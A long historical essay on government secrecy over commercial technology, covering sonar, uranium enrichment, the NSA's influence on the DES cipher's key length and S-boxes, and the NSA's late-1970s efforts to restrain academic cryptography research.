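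A weaker civilian version was a good compromise for General Instrument because customers could do useful work with a less capable sonar than the Navy's. The limit was also easy to define by the number and width of the beams. But such a compromise lasts only until someone else sells a better product, and after 1990 sonar makers offered increasingly narrow beams.

Declassification gave Honeywell more freedom because it could license the detector itself to other manufacturers. But the company had to wait until the Defense Department no longer considered the technology worth keeping secret. General Instrument could offer to sell a less capable product if the Navy let it sell earlier.

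KMS and the seven enrichment companies received permission to work with secret information. This was the quickest route for KMS, but the company then needed the AEC's permission to publish, and the AEC also funded its strongest competitors. SILEX's owners could develop and license their process under similar restrictions.

No one needs permission to rediscover a classified idea independently, but rediscovery mostly benefits outsiders, and the company that did the secret work may get nothing. Astronomers rediscovered a military idea for correcting the blur that the atmosphere causes in starlight. A telescope can correct this blur with a flexible mirror if there is a bright star near the object being observed to measure the blur by. Few objects have one, so researchers proposed making an artificial star with a laser. The physicist William Happer proposed this in secret in 1982, and the French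 astronomers Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie published the idea independently in 1985, according to *Laser guide star adaptive optics*.

The Defense Department declassified much of its work on the technique in May 1991, six years after the French paper. Robert Fugate, who led some of that work, showed his results to the American Astronomical Society in Seattle that month, as Duffner recounts. *Making Stars to See Stars*, a 1992 article in *Physics Today*, describes astronomers as delighted. They had known the principle for years, but the military had built and tested working systems. Secrecy kept the idea from outsiders for only three years but protected the engineering experience for longer. A company in the same position could still have a valuable head start after losing its secret, if the government then let it sell.

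The threat of rediscovery can also persuade officials to release a technology, as it did with Sea Beam. But when the AEC faced the same threat from German and Dutch centrifuges, it asked those countries to adopt secrecy too. Officials probably feared a foreign navy with a good map of the seabed less than another country with nuclear weapons.

### Why some secrets lasted longer

Uranium enrichment was easier to control because it had few customers, mostly electric utilities, and the raw material was also controlled. A large commercial plant was hard to finance without the government's help. The gaseous diffusion plant in Paducah, Kentucky, covered 74 acres and used 2,550 megawatts of electricity at full capacity, so nobody could have built one unnoticed.

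The centrifuge weakened this last advantage. Union Carbide thought a small secret plant might need only four megawatts and a modest building. AEC staff therefore recommended controls on centrifuge exports and uranium trade as well as classification, because they expected classification to slow the spread of only the latest advances. A barrier can last a long time when a technology requires large plants and scarce materials and has few buyers, but a technical improvement can remove one of those conditions.

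Enrichment companies can also do business without revealing how their process works, because they sell enriched uranium and keep the machinery in a guarded plant. The government could therefore license a commercial SILEX plant and keep the process classified. But the buyer of a sonar or an infrared camera can analyze the device, as a buyer of Conductron's radar-absorbing tiles could have done.

Honeywell's detector had none of these physical advantages. It was a small silicon device with many potential buyers, yet it stayed secret until 1992. The defense contract bound the company that knew most about it, which was probably enough to keep it secret while no outsider was close to the same design. A contract is a fragile barrier, though, because a competitor not bound by one could develop a similar device and start selling it.

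### The missing cases

These examples are a biased sample because they leave out inventions that stayed secret. A company whose invention never got out has no customers to write about it, and its staff may not be free to write memoirs. According to Scienceline (2015), Wellerstein had to piece together the history of laser fusion from recently declassified documents and Freedom of Information Act requests. The famous cases therefore probably make secrecy look easier to escape than it is. But the sample also leaves out civilian products that an agency approved quickly, because there was no dispute for historians to study.

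The public knows about the SILEX decision partly because the Energy Department must publish a notice each time it classifies a private idea. The department adopted that rule in 1998, after public interest groups criticized its power to classify such ideas. Secrecy News once reported that SILEX was the only private technology the government had classified in this way, but had to correct itself when the head of the department's classification office remembered at least one other, a laser process for separating isotopes.

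Financial Advisor reports that some patent secrecy orders from the early 1940s are still in force. Wellerstein believes they almost certainly concern nuclear technology but has no way to check.

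## What did the National Security Agency do to the Data Encryption Standard?

In the mid-1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) helped IBM bring a strong commercial cipher to market, but persuaded the company to shorten the cipher's key. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also protects the American government's own, so the open sale of a good cipher could both help and threaten its work. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. It could resist a powerful attack that seems to have been unknown outside IBM and the intelligence world, and at the NSA's request IBM did not explain how.

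### A cipher for cash machines

Horst Feistel, a German-born physicist who had worked on identifying friendly aircraft, joined IBM's research laboratory in 1968, where he designed a cipher called Lucifer. His manager, Konheim, says in *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology* that Feistel meant to call the program "Demonstration", but the programming language limited the length of file names, so it became "Demon". A colleague may have suggested the name Lucifer.

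Lucifer had no obvious buyer at first. Then in 1971 Lloyds Bank of London asked IBM how to secure transactions from a cash-dispensing terminal, according to NSA historian Johnson (1998) in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*. IBM was already developing such terminals for Lloyds, and one went into service in Essex in 1972. The bank used encryption to check the number a customer typed against the account number on the card.

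Walter Tuchman led the IBM group that turned Lucifer into a product. The group had first considered the Hill cipher, a method from 1929, but that cipher is linear, so someone who has a few messages in both plain and encrypted form can solve a set of equations for the key. IBM worried that selling a weak cipher would embarrass the company, so it hired two outside experts to attack Lucifer. One said he could break it with 20 pairs of plain and encrypted text, but he didn't succeed. The other, the mathematician James Simons, had worked for an NSA contractor. He found no attack that took much less work than trying keys one after another.

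### The secrecy order on Feistel's patent

IBM applied for a patent on Feistel's cipher on June 30, 1971. Konheim writes that the patent office imposed a secrecy order on October 17, 1973, and lifted it on November 14. *The Data Encryption Standard*, an appendix to a 1987 study for Congress, mentions no order. It states that the NSA reviewed IBM's algorithms during the patent process and chose not to classify them.

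Both accounts can be true, because the agency may have obtained a secrecy order while it decided whether to classify the algorithms. Konheim gives exact dates, and he spoke to Victor Siber, a patent attorney at IBM's laboratory at the time. Siber recalled that IBM had filed several European applications and withdrew them when the order arrived. Konheim's memory isn't perfect, since he says the NSA took nearly a year and a half to act, but his own dates make it more than two years. Still, Feistel's application was probably under an order briefly. Neither account mentions an order on IBM's other cipher patents.

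The order came too late to keep the idea secret, because Feistel had described Lucifer in *Scientific American* that May. His American patent was issued in March 1974, so IBM's main loss was probably patent protection in Europe.

Siber suggested to Konheim that the government may have wanted the order for "some bargaining advantage". The timing is consistent with this. The NSA had been discussing a public encryption standard with another agency since February 1973, and it soon began working with IBM on one. But Siber gave this explanation years later, and an official who had not read *Scientific American* could have caused the same four-week delay.

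### The search for a standard

The other agency was the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which set standards for the federal government's computers. The bureau wanted one cipher for all unclassified government data. Ruth Davis, who ran its computer institute, asked the NSA to help judge the candidates because few people elsewhere had the expertise. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the bureau intended to publish every detail of the cipher, so its security had to depend only on keeping the key secret.

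The bureau issued its first call for algorithms in May 1973. Richard "Dickie" George, who had served on one of the NSA's evaluation teams, recalled in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* that most of the replies asked for grants to study the problem. In December the NSA reported that nothing suitable had come in.

Johnson writes that the agency then began work on its own algorithm, until deputy director Howard Rosenblum discovered that Tuchman was adapting Lucifer for general use. The NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on the changes. George, however, remembered that the agency had decided early on not to submit a design because it expected people to distrust an NSA design. Perhaps it prepared a fallback that it hoped never to use. The clearance let Tuchman learn from the country's best codebreakers, but it also barred him from repeating any classified information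 they shared.

IBM answered the second call, in August 1974. George recalled three submissions, two of them acceptable. IBM's rival used a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. This would have been secure, but George said distributing the keys would have been "horrendous". The NSA and the Justice Department approved publication of IBM's cipher, and the bureau printed it in March 1975.

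The bureau received comments from 18 companies or other industry sources, ten federal sources and one member of Congress. There were eight objections that the cipher was not secure enough and ten that it would disadvantage makers of computers not designed around 64-bit units. One commenter pointed out that the government had no policy on exporting devices that used the cipher. The bureau did not change the algorithm, but it briefed the Justice Department on competition. IBM let anyone make, use and sell the cipher in the United States without paying royalties on three of its patents.

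The bureau also held two workshops for critics. The first, in August 1976, covered the cost of breaking the cipher. The second, on the cipher's mathematics, probably took place that September, according to the bureau's chronology, although the Senate later dated it to 1977. If the September date is right, outside mathematicians could object before the Commerce Department approved the standard in November 1976, but they had little time. IBM also would not tell them all its reasons for the design.

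### How the cipher works

DES is a block cipher, meaning it encrypts data in pieces of a fixed size. It uses a 56-bit key to turn each 64-bit block, enough for eight letters of ordinary text, into another 64 bits. The same key reverses the process.

The cipher scrambles each block in 16 rounds. In each round it takes one half of the block, expands it from 32 bits to 48 by repeating some bits, and combines it with 48 bits drawn from the key. The combining rule gives a 1 where two bits differ and a 0 where they match. The result goes through eight S-boxes, substitution tables that each replace six bits with four. The cipher shuffles the 32 bits that come out, combines them with the other half of the block, and swaps the halves for the next round.

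All the steps except the S-boxes are linear, like the Hill cipher. Without the S-boxes, an attacker could write the whole cipher as a set of equations and solve for the key in moments, however long it was. Good S-box tables make this impossible, but their quality is hard to judge by looking at them. The bureau published all the entries, so anyone could build a working device from them, but outsiders could not tell why IBM had chosen those numbers. If someone had arranged the entries to contain a hidden pattern, which critics called a trap door, that person might be able to read messages without the key.

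### Why 56 bits?

An attacker who knows the cipher but finds no weakness in it has to try every key, a method known as brute force. Each added bit doubles the number of keys. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16. Adding eight bits would multiply that number by 2^8, or 256, and removing eight would divide it by 256.

IBM started with longer keys. The 1987 study describes Lucifer as a 128-bit algorithm and the one IBM built for cash machines as 64-bit. According to Johnson's history, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to go from 64 bits down to 48, and they compromised on 56. The NSA blacked out that passage when it released the history in 2007, but included it in a fuller text released later.

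According to the same passage, the agency's staff had disagreed about helping the bureau at all. Those who intercepted foreign messages had reason to fear that a good American standard would spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting telephone calls of the American government and defense companies on a large scale. The NSA decided that protecting American communications mattered more, and then looked for ways to limit the damage. It wondered if a cipher could be secure against everything except massive brute force, yet "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature" by someone with a lot of money. It also saw an advantage in a single dominant standard, which might drive out competing ciphers and leave the agency with fewer to worry about.

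The agency therefore wanted a cipher that could be broken only by trying possible keys one after another, which a rich organization could afford to do. The longer the key, the more this search would cost.

### The price of a key

Participants at the 1976 workshop argued about the cost of a brute-force attack. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), bureau officials said that such an attack would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Critics had in mind a purpose-built machine with many chips trying keys at once. Most participants thought this machine would take two to ten years to build, cost $10 million to $12 million, and need between six months and ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Johnson gives the critics' estimate as about $9 million.

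A 48-bit key would have 256 times fewer possible values, so searching them in the same time would take about 256 times less hardware. The $10 million to $12 million machine would have cost roughly $40,000 to $47,000, plus the cost of designing it. Many companies could have paid that, and so could a criminal who hoped to rob a bank. With a 64-bit key, the machine would have cost $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion, a serious obstacle even for the NSA. At 56 bits, a government or a large corporation could afford an attack, but almost no one else could, at least for some years.

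Then chips became cheaper. In 1997 a large network of ordinary computers found a DES key in about five months. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for about $130,000 that found a key in 4.5 days on average, NIST reports. That is half the time needed to try every key. The table shows how long the same machine would have taken with the other two key lengths at the same speed.

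| Key length | Possible keys | Average search on the 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits (the NSA's aim) | 2.8 × 10^14 | 25 minutes |
| 56 bits (the standard) | 7.2 × 10^16 | 4.5 days |
| 64 bits (IBM's starting point) | 1.8 × 10^19 | 3.2 years |

The bureau had expected the standard to last about 15 years, and the machine appeared 21 years after the standard was published, so by that measure the key was long enough. But the critics had also said some data would stay sensitive much longer than the bureau assumed. Anyone who had recorded encrypted messages in the 1980s could read them in 1998 for the price of the machine.

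Customers could also get around the short key by running DES three times on the same block with different keys, for an effective length of 112 or 168 bits. The bureau and Tuchman both knew this, though the bureau did not stress it in public. A bank could therefore restore the strength the NSA had given up in its compromise if it accepted slower encryption, whereas a ship's crew could not narrow the beams of the weaker sonar that General Instrument sold to civilians. The compromise mainly limited customers who used the standard unmodified.

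### Four accounts of the changes

By 1976 many academics suspected that the NSA had deliberately weakened the cipher. David Kahn, a leading historian of codes, popularized the idea of a trap door. The Senate committee investigated in late 1977, interviewed people at the agencies and IBM, and read more than 200 pages of documents. Its published summary, Tuchman's statements, Johnson's history and George's 2011 talk all describe the same changes differently.

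| | Key length | S-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | The NSA convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient | The NSA helped indirectly, and IBM made the decisions |
| Tuchman | The limits of chip design determined it | IBM changed them to meet a new security requirement and to suit its electronics |
| Johnson | The NSA wanted 48 bits and settled for 56 | The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen them |
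| George | The NSA saw no need to change anything except the S-boxes | The NSA had to change them |

Johnson's account of the key length is the most believable. He wrote a classified history for colleagues, with access to the agency's files, and had no reason to invent a story that supported the agency's critics. The Senate committee's milder wording also supports his account. Tuchman gave his explanation to Konheim by email decades later. Limited chip space may have made IBM more willing to accept a shorter key, but it doesn't explain why the NSA asked for one.

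George's statement is harder to reconcile with the history. He had spent a year studying contemporary documents, and he admitted that the notes of different teams disagreed. He may have meant only changes to the algorithm after IBM submitted it. In his abstract for *NSA's Role in the Development of DES* (George, 2011), he writes that the agency worked with IBM on modifying "the submitted algorithm". However, according to the 1987 study, IBM submitted exactly the cipher that the bureau later published, which would mean that all the changes came before submission.

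The Senate summary is accurate but incomplete, and could easily mislead. It reported that the NSA "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way" and that IBM had agreed the key was more than adequate for commercial use. It did not mention that the agency had asked for a 48-bit key or had hoped to keep some way of attacking the cipher. The committee had done a classified study, so it may have known both facts and been unable to publish them. Most of the scientists it consulted thought the standard would be safe for five to ten years, which proved right. The summary also noted that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. This is good evidence that the agency considered the cipher sound, since a flaw could have harmed the American banking system.

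It is still unclear who improved the S-boxes. According to NIST, Tuchman told one of the workshops that he had changed them to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about. It sounds as if the NSA told him about it, but in his email to Konheim he credited IBM's researchers with discovering the attack behind the requirement. The NSA may have confirmed what IBM had found, or pointed IBM's engineers toward something they then worked out themselves. All four accounts agree that nobody weakened the S-boxes.

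Gizmodo quotes a 2003 paper by the political scientist Jay Stowsky of Berkeley, who wrote that the NSA "struck a deal with IBM" and received prepublication review and the right to regulate key length in return. This account overstates the NSA's control over key length, because an agency with the right to set it would not have had to compromise. The claim about review is also doubtful. Konheim recalls that the physicist Richard Garwin advised IBM not to require reviews before publication, and that the company followed his advice. But IBM did keep quiet about one subject at the NSA's request.

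### The attack that IBM kept secret

At the workshop on mathematics, participants complained that they could not fully assess the cipher without all the design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had produced sensitive information that the agency had asked it not to discuss publicly. Tuchman later told Konheim that the NSA had cared most about keeping the criteria secret, especially what IBM called the "T-attack".

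The rest of the world learned of this attack around 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and published it as differential cryptanalysis. Schneier explains in *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis* that the method is statistical. The attacker collects a great many messages and their encrypted versions and uses them to work out the key.

The attacker has the target encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a few chosen bits, using the same secret key for both. Within a round, the cipher combines both messages with the same key bits, which doesn't change which bits differ between them. The attacker therefore knows how the two messages differ as they enter the S-boxes, even without knowing the key.

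A particular input difference to an S-box may produce a particular output difference more often than chance would suggest. The attacker strings together the most likely of these steps to predict the difference just before the last round, then guesses some of the key bits used in that round and works backward from the encrypted pairs. The predicted difference appears unusually often if the guess is right, while a wrong guess gives more or less random results.

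Small improvements to the S-boxes make this much harder, because the chances multiply from round to round. Suppose, for simplicity, that a predicted difference survives each round one time in four. It will survive 15 rounds in about one in a billion pairs, and a determined attacker might collect that many. If better S-boxes reduce the chance per round to one in sixteen, it will survive in only about one in 10^18 pairs. That is more than the number of DES keys, so the attacker would do better to try every key.

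Don Coppersmith, an IBM mathematician who had worked on DES, finally described the defenses in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He wrote that the designers had built in safeguards against differential cryptanalysis from the beginning. As a result, the attack needs more than 10^15 bytes of text chosen by the attacker. Konheim describes a DES chip that encrypted a 64-bit block in 16 microseconds. At that speed, encrypting that much text would have taken more than 60 years, and the chip's owner would have had to cooperate throughout.

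Coppersmith was defending his own work, since he had helped design the S-boxes, and he acknowledged having "strong opinions" about the history of DES in a disclaimer quoted in a mailing-list message, *Re* (1994). But other people could test his main claim by attacking the cipher, and their results supported it. NIST concluded that the S-box changes had strengthened DES against attacks that were not public in 1977, and decades of study by outsiders found no trap door. This is better evidence than George's assurance that the NSA had not been "good enough to sneak things in".

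The NSA had a plausible reason for secrecy. Differential cryptanalysis works against many ciphers, including Lucifer, and foreign governments would have learned from an explanation of the S-boxes how to find weaknesses in other countries' ciphers and repair their own. Outsiders rediscovered the attack about 16 years after DES was designed. Until then, the NSA may have been able to read messages that it otherwise could not have, although it has published nothing to show that it did.

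Buyers of DES had to take the word of IBM and the NSA that the tables were sound, and the refusal to explain them encouraged the rumors of a trap door. Engineers who designed competing ciphers in the 1980s did not know about the attack, and several of their designs turned out to be vulnerable to it. A company selling one of these ciphers could have lost customers because of a weakness that IBM had known how to avoid years before. The secrecy thus gave IBM's cipher a commercial advantage, even though IBM charged no royalties for it.

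### A product the agency let through

The NSA did not suppress DES, and the cipher reached a large market. By the end of 1977, IBM had spent an estimated $6 million to $10 million on it, and the NSA had spent about $460,000. By January 1987, about 20 manufacturers had made devices that used DES, and the Defense Department was one of the largest federal buyers. Johnson writes that by the early 1990s it was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world. He cites a March 1994 study that counted 1,952 products in 33 countries, despite American export restrictions.

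IBM gave up less than inventors do in most secrecy disputes. It probably lost some European patents, accepted a shorter key than it had planned, and could not tell customers why its product was good. In return it received a federal endorsement and advice from the country's best codebreakers. Its engineers might have produced weaker S-boxes without the NSA's help, though this is uncertain because Tuchman credited IBM's researchers. For a bank in 1977, a 56-bit cipher with excellent S-boxes was a much safer purchase than a 64-bit cipher with a hidden flaw. The missing eight bits would have mattered more to a foreign ministry that expected the NSA to intercept its messages.

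The agency achieved this mostly by persuasion. The only legal order involved lasted four weeks and covered an idea already in print. The NSA had influence because it knew more about ciphers than anyone else and because IBM wanted the government to adopt its product. A company that had no interest in federal approval, or that had equally good codebreakers, could have ignored the NSA's advice on the key. University researchers and private inventors, who had less to gain from cooperating, resisted the agency's influence much more.

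The NSA's influence also depended on timing. It could bargain over every detail of the cipher while IBM was still designing it, but once the bureau published it, anyone with the skill could write a software version. Computation Planning announced the first software simulation in November 1975, a year before the government approved the standard. The bureau certified only hardware, saying it was faster and harder to tamper with. *The Data Encryption Standard* adds that software is much harder to keep from spreading abroad.

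George said the NSA had "greatly underestimated" how the internet would help outsiders build their own expertise. DES gave them a serious cipher to study, and in his view the agency's monopoly ended with DES. In 1987 the NSA proposed replacing it with a more sophisticated algorithm. By then the agency was keeping its new algorithms secret, which made them easier to control. The banks had already invested heavily in DES and asked to keep it.

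## Could the government suppress cryptography invented outside its control?

In the late 1970s the NSA tried several ways to keep outsiders' work on cryptography secret, but none worked for long. It obtained secrecy orders on two inventions in April 1978, but the patent office lifted both within six months. It also considered using export rules against researchers who published, and it sought a say in federal research grants. By 1982 it was relying on scientists to send in their papers voluntarily. IBM had cooperated with the agency because it wanted the government to adopt its cipher, but most of the people in these later disputes wanted only to publish their research or sell a product.

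### George Davida's cipher device

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. He had a federal grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). As was usual at the university, he signed over his patent rights to a research foundation, which filed a patent application in October 1977. The following April 21, a secrecy order arrived in the mail for Davida, a graduate student of his and the foundation. It allowed them to discuss the invention only with government agents. In testimony reprinted by the House Committee on Government Operations, a university official told Congress that the order gave no reason and did not explain how to appeal.

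Secrets are hard to keep at a university. Davida first heard of the order by telephone, while several students in his office listened. His department may have already sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. The order required him to name the people he had sent the report to, which would have involved his colleagues. He also worried that if the material leaked, he might have to prove he was not the source.

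The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, asked the NSF for help. Then the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and the *New York Times* reported the story. On June 15, about eight weeks after the order arrived, Davida received a one-paragraph notice canceling it.

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became NSA director in July 1977, called the secrecy order a bureaucratic error. A middle-level employee had been able to request it, and the material had already appeared in print. Inman also thought that anyone who applied for a patent meant to share the idea only for profit. Davida replied that the university would have received most of any profit and could have spent it on research.

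The secrecy order was also doubtful because of how the invention was funded. Davida's patent acknowledges that the government had rights in it under the NSF grant. The House committee read the law to mean that only the NSF could then request an order, and the NSF encourages its researchers to publish.

### Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler

In October 1977, Carl Nicolai and two other engineers applied for a patent on a voice scrambler for telephones and radios. They said it would cost much less than the scramblers already on sale. The NSA obtained a secrecy order on it at about the same time as the one on Davida's device, but in Nicolai's case the director made the decision himself.

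NSA staff disagreed about the scrambler, according to *NSA Comes Out of the Closet*, an internal history from 1996. Two directorates, Research and Engineering and Communications Security, saw no need for a secrecy order. Howard Rosenblum, who had earlier noticed IBM's work on its cipher, pointed out that the scrambler relied on spread spectrum, a well-known way of spreading a signal over many radio frequencies. So many unclassified systems already used the technique that he thought it "too late to try to close the door". The Operations directorate considered the invention dangerous, and Inman sided with it, choosing to "err on the side of national security". The NSA declassified the history in 2021 but kept its author's name secret (*Security quote of the week*, 2021). A reader's comment on the blog Schneier on Security (2021) quotes the passage about Nicolai.

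He told the journal *Science* much the same in October 1978, so the second-hand quotation is probably reliable. Inman said he had set up a senior review of secrecy requests after the publicity about Davida, and that Nicolai's application went through it. That is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the two orders came at about the same time, before the publicity. Perhaps the reviewers considered Nicolai's order only after the agency had obtained it.

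Nicolai complained publicly that the order looked like part of a plan "to limit the privacy of the American people". The patent office lifted the order on October 11, 1978, and granted the patent in February 1980. Inman recalled that he had heard from the inventors' lawyer and their publicity agent on the same day. He thought the dispute had given them free advertising, since buyers would assume that a scrambler the NSA wanted to restrict must be good. The order may not have delayed the patent, because the office would have kept examining the application.

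The NSA became more cautious afterward. A board of its most senior employees now had to agree to every request, and in one year the agency gave up 62 orders. By March 1980 it had only seven left, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

### Keys that anyone may know

Public-key cryptography was a larger problem for the agency than two patent applications. With an ordinary cipher such as DES, both sides need the same secret key before they can communicate. A bank can deliver keys to its branches, but two strangers have no safe way to agree on one. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a solution in November 1976. In their system, now called public-key cryptography, each person has two related keys and publishes one of them. The House committee's report compares this to a mailbox lock with two combinations. The owner gives everyone the combination for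 putting letters in and keeps secret the one for taking them out.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a practical way to encrypt messages using published numbers, known as RSA after their initials. In a small example, the receiver multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33. She publishes 33 and an encrypting number, 3. To send her the message 4, someone raises 4 to the power 3, which gives 64, and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the encrypted message. To decrypt it, she raises 31 to the power of her secret number, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4.

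The receiver keeps the 7 secret. To find it, she subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20. She then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when she multiplies it by 3 and divides by 20. 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and calculate the 7 the same way. But when each prime had 100 digits or more, nobody knew how to recover them from their product in a reasonable time.

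The NSA considered the Stanford technique classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked it out without access to secret material. Corrigan-Gibbs writes in *Keeping Secrets* that the agency feared such publications would severely hamper intelligence operations. However, a secrecy order could not undo the paper's publication once it was in print.

### Is publishing a paper an export?

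In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that was planning a symposium on cryptography in Ithaca, New York. He said that many of the papers would need government approval under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, export rules that treated encryption devices, and technical data about them, as munitions. On his reading, a scientist who published a paper that foreigners could read was exporting it.

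*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that Meyer signed as a member of the society and gave only his home address. The IEEE held the symposium anyway, and the government did nothing. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them if there were legal trouble.

A reporter for *Science* soon discovered where Meyer worked. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that he had acted on his own, and Inman later called it "baseless" to say that the agency had used the export rules to suppress scholarship. Johnson, the NSA historian, agrees that Meyer acted on his own, but writes that the agency had "hunted diligently" for a way to stop cryptography from going public. Meyer's idea was one of several it was considering.

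In May 1978, the Justice Department concluded in an opinion for Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The opinion left room for a review before publication if the rules were precise and the procedure fair.

Inman disagreed. He relied on a court decision from the same year, *United States v. Edler Industries*, about a company that had exported data on rocket and missile parts without a license. The court upheld the export rules only by reading them narrowly to cover data closely related to specific items on the munitions list. The Justice Department replied that blueprints for military equipment raised different questions from cryptographic ideas, and kept its view.

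The government did not publish the opinion, which became public only in February 1980, when a House subcommittee put it in the record of a hearing. For almost two years, few of the scientists who worried about prosecution knew that the government's own lawyers supported their position.

### Grants with conditions

The NSA also tried to influence the agencies that paid for the research. In 1975 an NSF grantee who also worked with the NSA said that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control of all cryptographic work. When an NSF official, Fred Weingarten, told them what the lawyers had found, they dropped the point, remarking offhand that they would have to get a law passed.

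The NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals, but refused to accept secret objections. Three weeks later, the NSA's Corry thanked the NSF for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of grants. John Pasta, who ran the NSF division involved, told his superiors that he had not agreed to do so.

The dispute became public in August 1980, when the NSF told Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his research. An official called it an "interagency matter". The next day Inman telephoned Adleman and offered him NSA money for the work. Adleman did not want it, and he wondered what would happen if the agency decided to classify his results and he refused.

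Inman told *Science* that the proposals from Adleman and Rivest had simply looked like good ones to start a funding program with. But according to Wallerstein, the NSA had decided that open publication of the likely results would seriously harm national security. Both explanations may be true, because an agency that pays for research can set conditions on it. Wallerstein's account makes Adleman's caution look sensible.

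The NSF funded Adleman in December 1980, on terms that gave the government part of what it wanted. He had to report any results that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days during a review. If the government classified the results, he had to help secure his notes. MIT objected to the same language in Rivest's grant, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts. Rivest received his money in September 1981, after the two sides agreed on new wording. The NSA made the first award from its own unclassified program in fiscal 1982. Hellman, who had been a leading critic of DES, was one of the first applicants.

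### Inman's case for restraint

In January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director, Inman argued that codebreaking works only while the other side doesn't know its cipher is weak. If a professor finds the same weakness and publishes it, a foreign government can read the paper and change its cipher. The United States then loses a source of intelligence, perhaps for good. The NSA can't warn the professor beforehand without giving away what it can read.

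Published research could also endanger American codes. A scholar might independently discover and publish a principle used in the NSA's own equipment, and an adversary could then attack that equipment. The agency couldn't replace it quickly. Wallerstein reports that some machines still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

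Inman told the House subcommittee in 1980 that the government had already examined every idea outsiders had published, and he did not claim that they had done much harm yet. Because his staff knew where their own research had led, they were more afraid of what the same outsiders might discover in the next ten years.

He proposed a fairly modest remedy. The government would restrict only a central core of information, under rules as clear as secrecy allowed. It would have to prove its case before a judge, and it would promptly compensate anyone who lost money. Inventors under secrecy orders had no such hearing, and few had been paid.

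Inman's argument was weakest in its evidence. He said that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication had caused the country to lose vital information, but he couldn't describe them in public. The history of DES gives him some support, because IBM kept an attack secret that, if published early, would have helped any government whose ciphers were vulnerable to it.

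### The researchers' reply

Davida and David Kahn, the historian of codes, answered Inman at the 1980 hearing. Kahn thought policing ideas was impossible and would hurt the country much more than it helped. He had written that most military and diplomatic networks already used ciphers that nobody could break in practice. If so, a major power had little to learn from academic papers. This argument is weaker for smaller countries. One of the NSA's codebreaking groups worried mainly about Third World governments, which might buy better equipment if public debate made them aware of their weaknesses.

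Davida objected to the idea of a central core. In computer science, he said, there was often little difference between theory and application, because a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into an encrypting machine almost overnight. A rule against dangerous applications would therefore also restrict ordinary mathematics. This is a serious problem for Inman's plan, but it also supports Inman's fear that a theoretical paper could have practical effects very quickly.

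Civilians also needed protection, because banks were starting to move money electronically. Wallerstein warned that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by altering stored or transmitted data. Strong encryption would be one defense, so too much secrecy could damage national security. Inman accepted that outside research had benefits, and in later life he gave them more weight. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying that he would have been interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available, instead of guarding against damage to intelligence.

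### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman had first sought a new law. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a U.S. Cryptologic Board that could restrict sensitive material for up to five years, with violations punishable by up to five years in prison. Congress and the White House wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls on trade, and the bill never became law.

He also went to the University of California at Berkeley to talk to hostile professors. For an hour, he said, the meeting was "a dialogue of the deaf". Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues to suppose that the admiral was telling the truth, and they began to discuss compromises. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, later formed the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators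 and the NSA's general counsel.

The group had no access to secret evidence, so it worked on the assumption that some publications could harm national security. In May 1980 it voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of restraint before publication, and put off deciding whether one would be desirable. By mid-September its public members had still not received the Justice Department's opinion, which was more than two years old.

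The group rejected compulsory review. Under its final proposal, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Both participation and compliance would be voluntary.

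Hellman voted for the plan after Inman talked to him privately. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that reviewers could not separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

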